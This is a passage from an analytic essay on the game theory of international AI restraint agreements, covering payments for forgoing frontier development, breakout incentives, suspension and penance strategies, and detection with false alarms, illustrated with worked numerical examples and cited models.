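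One remedy is to leave the deal's end date uncertain. Suppose the deal has a 10 percent chance of ending after each year, and time preference alone gives the recipient a yearly weight of 0.9. The combined weight is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, just above the threshold, so the recipient keeps its promise. This deal lasts ten years on average, but a deal with a fixed ten-year term can unravel from the start. A 12 percent chance of ending each year would push the combined weight below the threshold.

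The uncertainty has to be open-ended. If both sides know that the deal will end within fifteen years, the unravelling can start from year fifteen. No government is likely to sign a treaty that ends by lottery, so it would be more natural to tie the end to an event that nobody can date, such as agreement among experts that frontier development has become safe. Finke discusses a council of experts for this purpose. But as the evidence came in, everyone would see the end approaching, and h would rise.

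The provider could instead promise a large final payment a year after the last regular one, on condition that the recipient has complied throughout. In the last year, the recipient has only this payment left to lose, so it must be at least 44.4 for 0.9 times its size to reach 40. The same amount is enough in every earlier year, when the recipient also has regular payments to lose.

Game Theory 101's *Perhaps repeated interactions can solve the prisoner's dilemma…* concludes that repetition can solve the dilemma only if states do not know when their interaction will end. If they do know, a final payment can give the recipient a reason to comply until the end, but the provider may be tempted to withhold it because it has already received all the restraint it was paying for. The provider could deposit the money with a third party at the start, but it would still be tempted to skip the last regular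 delivery unless it would lose something by doing so.

### Agreements with a planned exit

These calculations matter because AI agreements may well have an end date. Finke recommends that an agreement to limit frontier AI run for five years, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties cannot agree on those conditions in time, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

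Finke's plan contains no payments, but suppose a provider added the yearly benefits from the example. If everyone expected the benefits to stop after five years, only four payments, worth 31 today, would remain after the first, so the recipient would break out immediately. If the extension to seven years were certain, the recipient would comply for one year and then break out, even if the provider did not anticipate this.

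A good chance of a longer deal would help much more. Suppose that after year five the arrangement continues indefinitely with probability q and otherwise ends. In year five the recipient has 90q to lose, so it complies only if q is at least 44 percent. A lower probability would be enough in earlier years, so compliance is hardest to sustain in year five, just before the decision. The deal's opponents also have most reason to press their case that year. Finke warns that a fixed expiry date gives interested parties a common moment to influence the renewal decision.

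Finke describes several ways that arms control treaties have dealt with the problem. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons had a 15-year term and could be extended by five years. Its successor, New START, had a ten-year term. The parties extended it by five years shortly before it was due to expire, and Russia suspended its participation during the extension, alleging American violations. The theory predicts this kind of behavior near the end of a treaty, but the war in Ukraine is a more obvious explanation.

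An agreement with no end date has no known last payment, but h can still be high. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 had no end date, and the United States left it in 2002. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, guaranteed a minimum term of about 14 years, after which any party could leave on two years' notice without giving a reason.

A right to withdraw has mixed effects on the bargain. If b is positive, the recipient gains nothing by leaving openly, since it would lose the benefits without having exploited them. If circumstances change, an open exit at least warns the provider. Finke proposes four months' notice, reasoning that the signatories would need time to react if an outside state began building a data centre large enough to match them.

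The notice period is more dangerous when the provider is leaving. Once the provider gives notice, the recipient knows the benefits will stop however it behaves. If the benefits continue for four months, a recipient that breaks out immediately gains 40 × 4/12, or about 13, and loses nothing. A provider that intends to leave would therefore do better to stop any benefit that helps with frontier development as soon as it gives notice, even though a recipient that had kept its word would have good reason to complain.

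### Patience and hidden progress between rival firms

Patient players can show restraint even when nobody pays them to. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two profit-seeking firms that develop AI. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to advance, from a complete pause to a maximum speed. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research or society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed slower than the firms' maximum. When the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

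When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium, and the firms cannot keep pace with safety permanently. When the risk is intermediate, both racing and pacing are equilibria, so two firms may race even though both would prefer to slow down together. When the risk is high, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

A lower discount rate can make pacing an equilibrium in more cases, and never in fewer. The reason differs from the one in the compliance condition. Racing firms keep moving further above the safety threshold, so the danger is greatest late in the race, and patient firms give that danger more weight. If the risk is the same at any distance above the threshold, this effect disappears, and the boundaries between the three cases do not depend on the discount rate.

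Fudenberg and Koh then add a lag before a firm deploys a new capability. Until deployment, the rival cannot see the capability, and it creates neither profit nor risk. When the risk is low, pacing fails at any lag, and when the risk is high enough, pacing survives any lag. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing survives only if the lag is below a certain maximum, because a firm that speeds up in secret builds a lead during the lag and keeps it after the rival finds out and starts to race.

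The lag in this model plays much the same role as T in the bargain, and greater patience can also increase the maximum lag. Suppose a firm's own capability raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's capability lowers them at a rate of 1, safety advances at half the firms' top speed, and the risk above the threshold is constant at 0.75. The paper's formula then gives a maximum lag of 0.27 units of time at a discount rate of 3, and 0.43 at a rate of 2. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the firms could shorten the lag by reporting on unreleased models. Inspectors in a recipient's laboratories could shorten T in the same way.

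The players in the model are firms, although according to a footnote the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. They apply less well to a recipient that is far behind, because only the more advanced firm's capability creates risk in the model, and in the pacing equilibrium a firm that is behind develops at full speed until it catches up. The bargain over benefits requires the state that is behind to stop, so the provider cannot rely on a shared fear of disaster and must use the benefits to make restraint worthwhile.

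## When breakout brings lasting gains

So far, breakout has brought only a one-time gain. When the provider stops the benefits, the recipient returns to its no-deal payoff of zero. But a state that has trained a frontier model keeps the model, and probably the data centre and the engineers too.

### An advantage that stays

Let f be the amount by which the recipient's payoff exceeds its no-deal payoff in every period after a breakout. The no-deal payoff already includes the value of any AI the recipient would have developed without a deal, so f measures only the gain from making a deal and then breaking it. For instance, the recipient may have trained its model on the provider's chips, or moved ahead of neighbours that were keeping similar promises.

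Breaking out now brings b + G in the current period and f in each later one, which is worth b + G + δf/(1 − δ) in total. Complying is at least as good when

δ(b − f)/(1 − δ) ≥ G, or δ ≥ G/(G + b − f).

This is the general formula from the second section with P, the payoff during punishment, set to f instead of zero. With b = 10, G = 40 and f = 8, the threshold is 40/42, or about 0.952, compared with 0.8 when breakout brings no lasting gain.

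| Lasting advantage f | Threshold for δ when B = 16 | Smallest sufficient B at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 10.44 |
| 4 | 0.870 | 14.44 |
| 8 | 0.952 | 18.44 |
| 9 | 0.976 | 19.44 |
| 10 | none | 20.44 |

At f = 10, the recipient does as well after a breakout as it did under the deal. It gains 40 by breaking out and loses nothing afterward, so no amount of patience will keep it in the deal. The provider can still offer more, but each one-unit increase in f raises the benefit it must offer by one unit per period, however patient the recipient is. The running example's benefit of 16, which was more than enough at δ = 0.9, is now too small if f is above about 5.6.

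But an advantage in AI may fade. Suppose f starts at 8 and halves every year because newer models elsewhere overtake the recipient's. At δ = 0.9, the whole advantage is then worth 13 today instead of 72, and the threshold falls from 0.952 to about 0.84. This makes compliance easier to sustain only if the recipient doesn't improve its models after the breakout. A state that uses its first frontier model to build the next one may keep its advantage or widen it.

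### Breakout as an investment

The condition also assumes that the gain comes at once and the loss later, but building frontier AI often reverses that order. The state first pays for chips, electricity and staff, and then waits for a model worth having.

To describe this, count payoffs from a new baseline in which the recipient has neither the benefits nor frontier AI. F drops out, because what the recipient gives up by holding back now appears as the value of the AI it could build. If it breaks out, it pays a cost K at once and still receives that period's benefit B. The benefits then stop. After L periods the new system starts to bring in v per period, and it does so forever. Complying is worth B/(1 − δ), and breaking out is worth B − K + δ^L·v/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging gives the condition for compliance:

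δB + (1 − δ)K ≥ δ^L·v.

With B = 10, K = 30, L = 3 and v = 15, the recipient complies at δ = 0.8, because the left side is 14 and the right side is 7.7. It breaks out at δ = 0.95, where the left side falls to 11 and the right side rises to 12.9. The recipient switches from complying to breaking out at δ ≈ 0.919.

Greater patience now makes breakout more attractive. Breaking out costs 30 this year and brings no reward for three years, but the more patient a government is, the more weight it gives to receiving 15 a year forever instead of 10. This reversal occurs whenever v is larger than B. If v is no larger than B, the recipient has no reason to break out at any δ, because it would be paying to replace its current income with one that is no larger and starts later.

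The next table shows the price of compliance in this example and in the original one, where the recipient gains 40 at once and nothing later. The two baselines differ, so only the direction of change is comparable.

| δ | Smallest sufficient B, immediate gain | Smallest sufficient B, investment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 23.14 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 16.00 | 2.10 |
| 0.9 | 10.44 | 8.82 |
| 0.95 | 8.11 | 11.96 |
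| 0.99 | 6.40 | 14.40 |

At δ = 0.7 the recipient would not build even without payment, so a provider that pays wastes its money. As δ approaches 1, the price approaches 15, the full yearly value of the system, because the building cost and the wait matter little to a state that looks far enough ahead.

A provider that does not want to pay more can try to make the project slower or more expensive, and export controls on chips could do both. At δ = 0.95 and B = 10, compliance would require a building cost of at least 67 instead of 30, or a wait of seven years instead of three.

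The previous section combined a government's time preference and the risk that outside events end the deal in δ. This section separates them because impatience makes the future system less valuable, but a change of government in the provider's capital does not. Suppose time preference alone gives the recipient a δ of 0.9. A deal that is sure to last is worth 100, and breaking out now is worth 89, so the recipient complies. Now suppose the deal has a 20 percent chance of ending each year, and that the recipient would start building as soon as it did. Complying is then worth only 87, so the recipient breaks out. Breaking out becomes the better choice at a yearly risk of about 12 percent. Multiplying 0.9 by 0.8 and putting the resulting 0.72 into the formula would lead to the wrong prediction that the recipient complies.

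In *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996) found a similar reversal in a model of conflict over time. In their model, parties who care more about the future can cooperate less, contrary to the common view. The waste from conflict increases with the value the parties put on the future, the potential growth of resources, the size of their initial resources, and the effectiveness of conflict.

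Their model contains no payments for restraint, but growth has the same effect in a deal that includes them. If the value of frontier AI starts at 15 and grows by 5 percent a year while the benefits stay at 10, a breakout at δ = 0.9 is worth about 179 instead of 89, so a recipient that would otherwise have kept its promise breaks it. A provider could respond by promising benefits that also grow, such as access to its best model each year instead of a fixed sum.

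### Why the cost of building helps a deal

*The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel, 2019) examines why a patient state that wants lasting gains might still accept payment to forgo nuclear weapons. In its model, an established power and a rising state bargain repeatedly, with no fixed end. The rising state can pay to build weapons, which would shift the balance of power and win it better terms from then on.

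The model has three outcomes. If the established power could credibly threaten a preventive war, the rising state does not build weapons and gets no concessions. If weapons cost too much, the rising state also does not build them, and the established power again has no need to offer concessions. Otherwise, the rising state can credibly threaten to build, and the established power immediately offers concessions that match the value of the weapons programme, which the rising state accepts.

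The investment condition shows where the room for agreement comes from. With a wait of one period, it becomes

B ≥ v − K(1 − δ)/δ.

With v = 15, K = 30 and δ = 0.95, the smallest benefit that keeps the rising state compliant is 13.42 a year. Suppose the two sides are dividing something of fixed value, so that a rising state with weapons would take 15 a year from its rival. The rival saves 1.58 in every later year by paying 13.42 instead. At δ = 0.95 those savings are worth 30 today, the same amount the rising state saves by not building weapons. The paying side keeps the whole saving here, but a recipient with more bargaining power could demand part of it.

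The same cost also discourages the established power from ending its concessions later. Spaniel explains that if it did, the rising state would start building weapons, using up money that the two sides could have shared. The rising state can carry out this threat in any period, so its restraint in one year does not weaken its position in the next.

A single offer works differently. In *A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament* (Benson and Wen, 2010), a government secretly decides whether to build weapons, and a stronger rival then either attacks or makes one offer in exchange for verified disarmament. When both sides act predictably, the rival never makes an offer. If the government expected one, it could save the cost of building and collect the money anyway, but the rival has no reason to pay a government that has not built anything. Offers appear in the model only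 when the rival is unsure whether the government has armed. In the repeated bargain, by contrast, the rival pays for continued restraint, which it wants every year.

A technology can therefore be too cheap for a deal. With K = 0, the price in the example is the full 15, and the provider saves nothing by paying. According to Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), a blog post on an early version of the model, a rising state does best when the cost of weapons is small enough to bear but large enough to be unattractive. If weapons were too cheap, the rising state would have so much bargaining power that its rival would lose interest in concessions. Spaniel (2016), in *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, adds that international efforts to make weapons more expensive often leave no party worse off and sometimes benefit the rising state directly. AI deals could become harder to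 reach as better algorithms lower the cost of training a given model. But the frontier also moves, so the cost of catching up with it may rise at the same time.

Higher building costs can also destroy a deal if the recipient expects them. Spaniel finds that when a state expects to lose the ability to build later, its rival cannot credibly promise to keep providing benefits, because it will have no reason to do so once the threat to build is gone. In the three-year investment example at δ = 0.95, building stops being worthwhile at a cost of 257. If the recipient expects the cost to pass that figure in five years, it can expect five years of benefits at 10 a year, worth about 45 today, whereas breaking out now is worth 237. A provider that announces tighter chip controls for the future may therefore cause the breakout it wants to prevent.

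A change in military power can have the same effect. *Arms Treaties and the Changing Credibility of Preventive War* (Spaniel 2019) considers a rival that cannot credibly threaten an attack today but will be able to later. The state that could build weapons must do so before then or lose its future concessions. Some AI proposals include sabotage of forbidden projects, and a recipient that expected the provider to become much better at sabotage would face a similar choice.

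Deals can also fail because the provider does not know what a breakout would cost the recipient. Suppose, again with a wait of one year and δ = 0.95, that the provider thinks K is 30 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1. The corresponding prices are 13.42 and 14.47 a year. If the recipient's system would harm the provider by 15 a year, the provider is better off offering the lower price and accepting a 10 percent chance of a breakout. It then has a 90 percent chance of saving 1.05 a year and a 10 percent chance of losing about half that. If the harm were 40 a year, the provider would be better off paying the higher price. *Bargaining Over the Bomb* similarly shows that under uncertainty the best offer can leave some chance that the other side builds.

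The model fits AI less well in two respects. As Duck of Minerva notes, it leaves out secret programmes, which would be a serious concern with AI. It also assumes that the two sides are dividing something of fixed value, whereas a recipient's frontier system might cure diseases in both countries or cause an accident that harms both. If the recipient values the system at 15 and the provider would lose only 5 from it, no payment suits both sides, and the provider should let the recipient build. Game Theory 101's *Bargaining over Proliferation*, a student lesson on Spaniel's model, concludes that explaining why a state acquires nuclear weapons requires explaining why bargaining failed. With AI, that conclusion holds only when the provider would lose more from the system than the smallest payment the recipient would accept.

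### A breakout that cannot be undone

Suppose a breakout that goes unanswered for long enough makes the recipient's gains permanent. Withdrawing benefits after that would be too late, and the usual theorems about patient players, which a later section covers, would not apply. Compliance would depend on the chance of catching the recipient in time.

The two-country model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, discussed earlier, is of this kind. One country is about six months ahead of the other. If either country discovers the other's breakout within the response window, it restarts its own programme and the two race.

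The payoffs come from assumptions about survival, control and cost. Each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and expects half of that control if the two pause together or race. Active development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe that wipes out everything of value is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. This gives each country four possible payoffs:

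- Both pause: 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5.
- It advances and the other does not respond in time: 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2.
- Both race: 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0.
- It waits while the other advances: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

Let p be the probability that a breakout comes to light in time. A country that breaks out then gets 1.0 with probability p and 3.2 otherwise, so complying is at least as good when

2.5 ≥ (1 − p) × 3.2 + p × 1.0, or p ≥ (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0) = 0.7/2.2.

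This is the 32 percent mentioned earlier. The formula is again (D − C)/(D − P), with the probability of detection, p, in place of δ. The punishment is weighted by δ in the repeated game because it comes later, and by p here because it may not come at all.

The threat to restart is credible because a country that discovers a breakout gets 1.0 by racing and only 0.6 by waiting. Detection doesn't have to be fast on average. If the response window is 12 months and discoveries occur at random at a constant rate, a 32 percent chance of discovery within the window corresponds to an average wait of 31 months. The model assumes there are no false alarms, which the next section covers.

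Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. The window for responding to the weaker country shrinks from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months after two years, so the countries need more monitoring to reach the same 32 percent. After month 18.9 in the main example, that monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them.

All these inputs are illustrative. *Agreements Have a Clock* acknowledges that no evidence guides the values for survival and control. It also assumes that a temporary lead is decisive. In its simulation, a weaker country that breaks out on the first day overtakes a stronger one that waits out the full 36-month pause. But the stronger country then restarts and is still first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. If only that final milestone counted, the breakout would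 not have been decisive.

Neither country in the model pays the other, but we can add a payment. Suppose a provider offers a benefit worth 0.3 over the life of the agreement, and a country that breaks out gets none of it. Compliance is then worth 2.8, and the required detection probability falls to 0.4/2.2, or 18 percent. If a successful cheater could also collect the whole benefit, the required probability would be 0.7/2.5, or 28 percent. Benefits therefore still help when a breakout is irreversible, but they help much more if the provider can withhold a large part until it has verified compliance.

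*Agreements Have a Clock* suggests that repeated renewals could make agreement easier, because a longer shadow of the future supports cooperation. This would be true if each renewal gave the countries more to lose, but it need not be if a successful breakout keeps yielding greater benefits than the agreement does. The patient recipient in the investment example broke out for this reason.

### Catastrophe risk and governments that doubt it

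A breakout may also endanger the state that attempts it. Let X be the loss the recipient expects from the catastrophe risk its own breakout adds, calculated as the added probability multiplied by the damage. The breakout gain falls from G to G − X, and the threshold becomes (G − X)/(G − X + b). Suppose the recipient believes a breakout adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost it 1,000. Then X is 20, the gain falls from 40 to 20, and the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.67. At X = 40, the recipient would hold back for any positive net benefit.

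The risk of disaster gives the recipient a reason to hold back only to the extent that breakout would increase that risk. If the recipient thinks the provider's own AI programme is likely to cause the same disaster anyway, holding back makes the recipient only slightly safer.

A continuing risk also reduces the lasting advantage. With f = 12 and b = 10, the deal fails however patient the recipient is. If running a frontier system also carried a half-percent chance each year of a loss of 1,000, the lasting advantage would fall to about 7. The threshold would then be 0.93, so a very patient recipient would comply.

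In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask how bad a catastrophe must be before fear alone makes a state pause. Two states each choose once between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every field. Pausing slows a state down but leaves it some chance of winning. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system, which would harm both states equally. If no loss of control occurs, the winner gets 1, and the loser gets 0 if the winner takes everything and more if it does not.

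In a winner-takes-all race between two equally capable states, with little uncertainty about the technology, the paper's formulas give two thresholds for pausing. If the other state pauses, a state should pause too when a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If the other state races, the threshold is 8.9. Between the two thresholds, the states face a problem of trust, since each would pause if it expected the other to pause.

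The recipient in the benefits bargain is usually behind, which raises both figures. A state might have a 12 percent chance of winning if both sides make the same choice and a 38 percent chance if it races while the leader pauses. Racing is therefore more tempting for this state than for the leader. If the leader pauses, the state will pause too only if a catastrophe is at least 3.6 times as bad as a win is good. If the leader races, the catastrophe must be at least 16.4 times as bad. In a deal like MIRI's, where the leading states stop too, the lower figure applies. If the provider keeps developing frontier AI while it pays others to hold back, the higher figure applies. A recipient that stops completely also gives up the small chance of winning that a pause would leave it.

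These figures assume the government believes the risk is 15 percent. The next table shows what happens if it believes the risk is lower. The table uses the paper's formulas for equally capable states but holds the speed gained by racing constant, whereas in the original model a single number sets both the risk and the speed.

| Believed risk of losing control after a racing win | Catastrophe needed if the rival pauses | Catastrophe needed if the rival races |
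|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.6 times a safe win | 8.9 times a safe win |
| 5% | 6.8 times | 32 times |
| 1% | 38 times | 171 times |

A government that puts the risk of human extinction at 1 percent might still pause if it considered extinction hundreds of times worse than losing the race, but it would not pause if it put the risk at zero, however bad it considered extinction.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly, citing open letters from researchers, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries founded from 2023 on. This evidence shows that concern has spread, but it is less informative about how much of a strategic lead a cabinet would give up to avoid the risk, which is what matters for the model. In the model, both states also view the cost the same way, and the paper leaves differing beliefs to future work.

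Doubt also has a large effect in the irreversible game. If both countries in *Agreements Have a Clock* believed the chance of catastrophe was zero in every case, the four payoffs would be 2.8, 4.2, 2.2 and 0.8. The required probability of detection would be 1.4/2.0, or 70 percent instead of 32. The agreement would be worth only 0.6 more than a race, compared with 1.5 before, so the countries would be willing to spend less on monitoring even though they would need more of it. At the monitoring costs in the paper, they would refuse to join.

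A government that dismisses the risk may still comply if it has little to gain from breaking out. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mutual restraint is worth 1 to each state, winning an AI race is worth U, and losing is worth nothing, as is a catastrophe. If a race ends in catastrophe with probability d, and the first state to defect would win a race that does not with probability w, restraint is stable when

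U × (1 − d) × w < 1.

Whether a state keeps the agreement can depend more on how much it values winning (U) than on how much it fears disaster (d). With U = 1.5 and d = 0.1, a state should keep the agreement as long as its chance of winning, w, is below 0.74. If it thinks d is zero, the limit drops only slightly, to 0.67. With U = 2 and d = 0, the limit is 0.5, and the agreement fails because defecting first should give a state at least an even chance of winning.

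The paper also overstates how easily a high risk can stabilise agreements between very ambitious states. It gives 1/U as the risk d above which racing is never worthwhile, but the inequality implies 1 − 1/U. For a state with U = 3, the risk would have to exceed 67 percent instead of 33 percent.

The provider can make up for a recipient's doubts about the danger by offering larger benefits. At δ = 0.9, a recipient that expects a catastrophe loss of 20 will comply for a gross benefit of 8.2, and one that expects none needs 10.4. A worried government therefore has a reason to appear unworried while it negotiates. The provider also can't easily persuade the recipient to accept less, because the recipient knows that the provider would gain by exaggerating the danger.

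A very high shared risk can weaken the deterrent too. *Agreements Have a Clock* also runs its game with the risks from its own simulation, in which racing from the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. At that level, a country that discovered a breakout would rather wait than join the race, so detection would not deter a rival that knew this. The threat to race becomes credible only after about six months of joint safety research have made racing less dangerous. A threat to stop a stream of benefits avoids this problem because the provider can carry it out without building anything dangerous.

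## Permanent and temporary withdrawal of benefits

So far, the provider has answered a breakout by stopping the benefits forever. If the recipient always complies and the provider never makes a mistake, this threat does no harm because the provider never has to carry it out. But a provider may wrongly detect a breakout, or regret ending a useful deal over a small offence. Parilina, Pisareva and Zaccour (2026) note in *Approximate perfect equilibria in finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with asymmetric players* that critics find such permanent punishments, called grim triggers, economically inefficient and fragile when players make random errors. The provider should usually prefer a shorter withdrawal if it would keep the recipient compliant.

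### How long a suspension has to be

Under a limited suspension, the provider withholds the benefits for N periods after a breakout and then resumes them. The recipient loses b in each of those periods, so it complies when

bδ(1 − δ^N) / (1 − δ) ≥ G.

With δ = 0.9, b = 10 and G = 40, the recipient loses 36.9 from a five-year suspension and 42.2 from a six-year suspension, so six years are enough for the loss to exceed G.

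| δ | Shortest suspension, G = 40 | Shortest suspension, G = 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | permanent | none is enough |
| 0.85 | 8 periods | none is enough |
| 0.9 | 6 periods | 21 periods |
| 0.95 | 5 periods | 11 periods |
| 0.99 | 5 periods | 9 periods |

Doubling the breakout gain at δ = 0.9 more than triples the length of suspension needed, because the recipient gives little weight to the later years. The recipient also has to be more patient if the punishment is shorter. *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a chapter of course notes from Northwestern University, works through a prisoner's dilemma in which the threshold for δ is 0.5 if the punishment is permanent, about 0.544 if it lasts three periods and about 0.618 if it lasts two.

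The formula assumes that both sides go back to their no-deal behaviour during the suspension, which is the equilibrium of the one-period game.

It also assumes that the recipient can't collect the breakout gain again while the benefits are suspended. Most of that gain depends on the benefits continuing. But if the provider's chips are still running in the recipient's data centres, the recipient might collect another 40 in the first year of the suspension. The total gain would then be worth 76, and the suspension would have to last 18 years instead of six. If the recipient collected 40 a third time, the total would be 108.4. That is more than the 90 it would lose if the benefits ended forever, so no suspension would be long enough.

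When the benefits resume, the recipient can break out again. With a six-year suspension, a recipient that breaks out every time the benefits return gets 95.8 in present value, less than the 100 it would get by complying. With a five-year suspension it gets 106.7, so making the suspension one year too short leads to a breakout every six years.

The provider could also forgive only once. Parilina and colleagues study a strategy in which players resume cooperation some time after the first violation but punish a second one until the end of the game. They choose the length of the first punishment by two rules. The violator must not gain from the violation and the punishment combined, and the wronged player must gain from resuming cooperation afterwards. For the recipient in the AI example, the first rule again gives a minimum of six years.

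Their game has a known last period, so the second rule sets a maximum. Near the end, too few years remain for the wronged player to gain from cooperating again. If the provider had the same payoffs as the recipient in a 20-year deal, it could forgive a breakout in year seven but not in year eight. An exact equilibrium would unravel from the last year, as before, so Parilina and colleagues look for approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a set amount by departing from its strategy.

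### Tit-for-tat

The best-known forgiving strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first period and then copies the other player's previous move. In the bargain, the provider would supply benefits this year if the recipient complied last year, and the recipient would comply if it received benefits last year. Belfield's chip agreement is similarly forgiving.

This punishment is too mild for the running example. A recipient that breaks out once and then returns to compliance spends one year holding back without benefits, which leaves it with −6 instead of 10. That loss of 16 a year from now is equivalent to a loss of 14.4 today, far less than the gain of 40. Even a recipient that did not discount the future at all would lose only 16, so greater patience would not help.

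If both sides keep copying each other, the recipient does even better. Its payoff alternates between 50 and −6, averaging 22 a year before discounting. Textbook versions of the prisoner's dilemma usually exclude this case by assuming that players get less from taking turns exploiting each other than from cooperating.

Tit-for-tat has another weakness even under that assumption. In the Northwestern notes, each player gets 2 when both cooperate and 1 when both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. The threat of retaliation deters a first violation if δ is at least 1/2. But suppose one player has just defected. Tit-for-tat tells the other to retaliate, and since each then copies the other's last move, they take turns defecting. The retaliating player gets 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on, whereas a player who ignored the offence would get 2 in every period. Retaliating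 is at least as good only when

3/(1 − δ²) ≥ 2/(1 − δ), or δ ≤ 1/2.

A player therefore has to be patient enough to be deterred by retaliation but impatient enough to carry it out, which is possible only when δ is exactly 1/2. At δ = 0.9, retaliating is worth 15.8 and ignoring the offence is worth 20, so the threat isn't credible and tit-for-tat is not a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

People in laboratory experiments nevertheless often seem to play something like tit-for-tat. In *It's Payback Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues reanalysed one such experiment and found that most of the apparent support for tit-for-tat fits a similar strategy, "Payback", which can be part of an equilibrium.

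### Earning the benefits back

A provider can make a short punishment harsher by asking the recipient to do something costly before the benefits return. The theory behind this comes from Dilip Abreu's *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (1988), which shows that one punishment for each player is enough to sustain any outcome that a subgame-perfect equilibrium can produce. The same punishment follows every violation by that player, large or small, and starts again from the beginning if the player resists it.

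An earlier paper by Abreu, quoted in the blog post *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2010), describes the best two-phase punishments in a cartel that treats all its members the same. These punishments have a "stick and carrot" form, in which the firms first go through an unpleasant phase and then return to the most attractive arrangement they can credibly offer each other.

In the AI bargain, the stick could be a few years in which the recipient forgoes frontier AI without receiving benefits, and the carrot would be the return of the full deal. Each year of this penance leaves the recipient 16 worse off than under the deal, because it loses the net benefit of 10 and still bears the burden of restraint, which is 6. At δ = 0.9, the discounted loss is 39 over three years and 49.5 over four. Four years of penance therefore replace six years of ordinary suspension, and the provider gets restraint throughout.

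The recipient must also be willing to accept the penance. If it refuses, it gets zero that year and faces the same penance the next year. It accepts as long as the penance and the deal that follows are together worth more than zero. They are worth 45 at the start of a four-year penance, about 2 at the start of a nine-year penance, and less than zero at the start of a ten-year penance. A nine-year penance is therefore almost as harsh as a permanent withdrawal, but the deal resumes afterward.

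The provider could instead demand a one-time penalty, such as a fine or the destruction of the chips used in the breakout. Suppose the benefits stop for one year, the recipient bears the penalty in that year, and the deal then resumes. To deter the breakout without exceeding the value of getting the deal back, the penalty must be between about 34.4 and 90. Goldlücke and Kranz (2015) find that stick-and-carrot punishments remain sufficient in a broad class of games in which players can pay each other money, even when they cannot observe each other perfectly.

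Abreu's result applies to games in which players choose simultaneously in each period. *When the Punishment Must Fit the Crime* (Mailath, Nocke and White, 2004) gives two examples in which players move one after another within a period and the response has to depend on what the violator did. A real deal may well be of this kind, since the provider delivers chips first and the recipient then decides how to use them.

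### Missed breakouts and false alarms

So far we have assumed that the provider detects every breakout after one period and never accuses a compliant recipient. Suppose instead that a breakout triggers an alarm with probability q, and that a false alarm occurs with probability ε in any period when the recipient complies. For example, inspectors might mistake a large permitted computing job for a forbidden training run.

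Under a grim trigger, any alarm ends the deal. A recipient that complies gets b now and keeps the deal with probability 1 − ε, so the deal is worth

V = b + δ(1 − ε)V, or V = b / (1 − δ(1 − ε)).

With δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, V falls from 100 to 69. A breakout brings in G at once but raises the chance of losing the deal from ε to q. The recipient complies when

δ(q − ε)V ≥ G.

In the example, the provider must detect at least about 69 percent of breakouts. Without false alarms, 44 percent would be enough. False alarms raise the requirement because they leave the recipient with a less valuable deal to lose and because complying does less to protect that deal.

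A limited suspension returns some of this lost value. If each alarm stops the benefits for N periods, the value of the deal and the condition for compliance become

V = b / (1 − δ + δε(1 − δ^N)) and δ(q − ε)(1 − δ^N)V ≥ G.

At q = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, an 11-year suspension still deters a breakout and raises V to about 76. Ten years would be slightly too short. The next table keeps q at 0.9 and varies the chance of a false alarm.

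| False alarms per year | Shortest suspension that deters | Value of the deal with that suspension | Value under permanent withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 years | 100 | 100 |
| 1% | 8 years | 95 | 92 |
| 5% | 11 years | 76 | 69 |
| 8% | 21 years | 61 | 58 |
| 10% | none is enough | – | 53, but does not deter |

Better monitoring adds more to the value of the deal than making withdrawal temporary. Replacing permanent withdrawal with an 11-year suspension adds 7, while keeping withdrawal permanent and reducing false alarms from 5 percent to 1 percent adds 23. If the false-alarm rate is above about 9 percent, the deal is worth so little to an honest recipient that even the threat of losing it permanently does not deter a breakout.

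The idea of temporary punishment after uncertain evidence comes from the economics of cartels. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that agree to restrict production but cannot see whether the others comply. They see only the market price, which falls when a firm overproduces but also when demand is weak. Whenever the price drops below an agreed trigger, all the firms return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then resume the cartel.

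No firm ever cheats in this equilibrium. Every price war follows from weak demand, and the firms know it. They still have to fight it, because if they ignored low prices, each would have a reason to overproduce. Green and Porter suggest that the American railway freight cartel of the 1880s may have worked this way. In their numerical example, which uses figures close to estimates for that cartel, a price war breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks.

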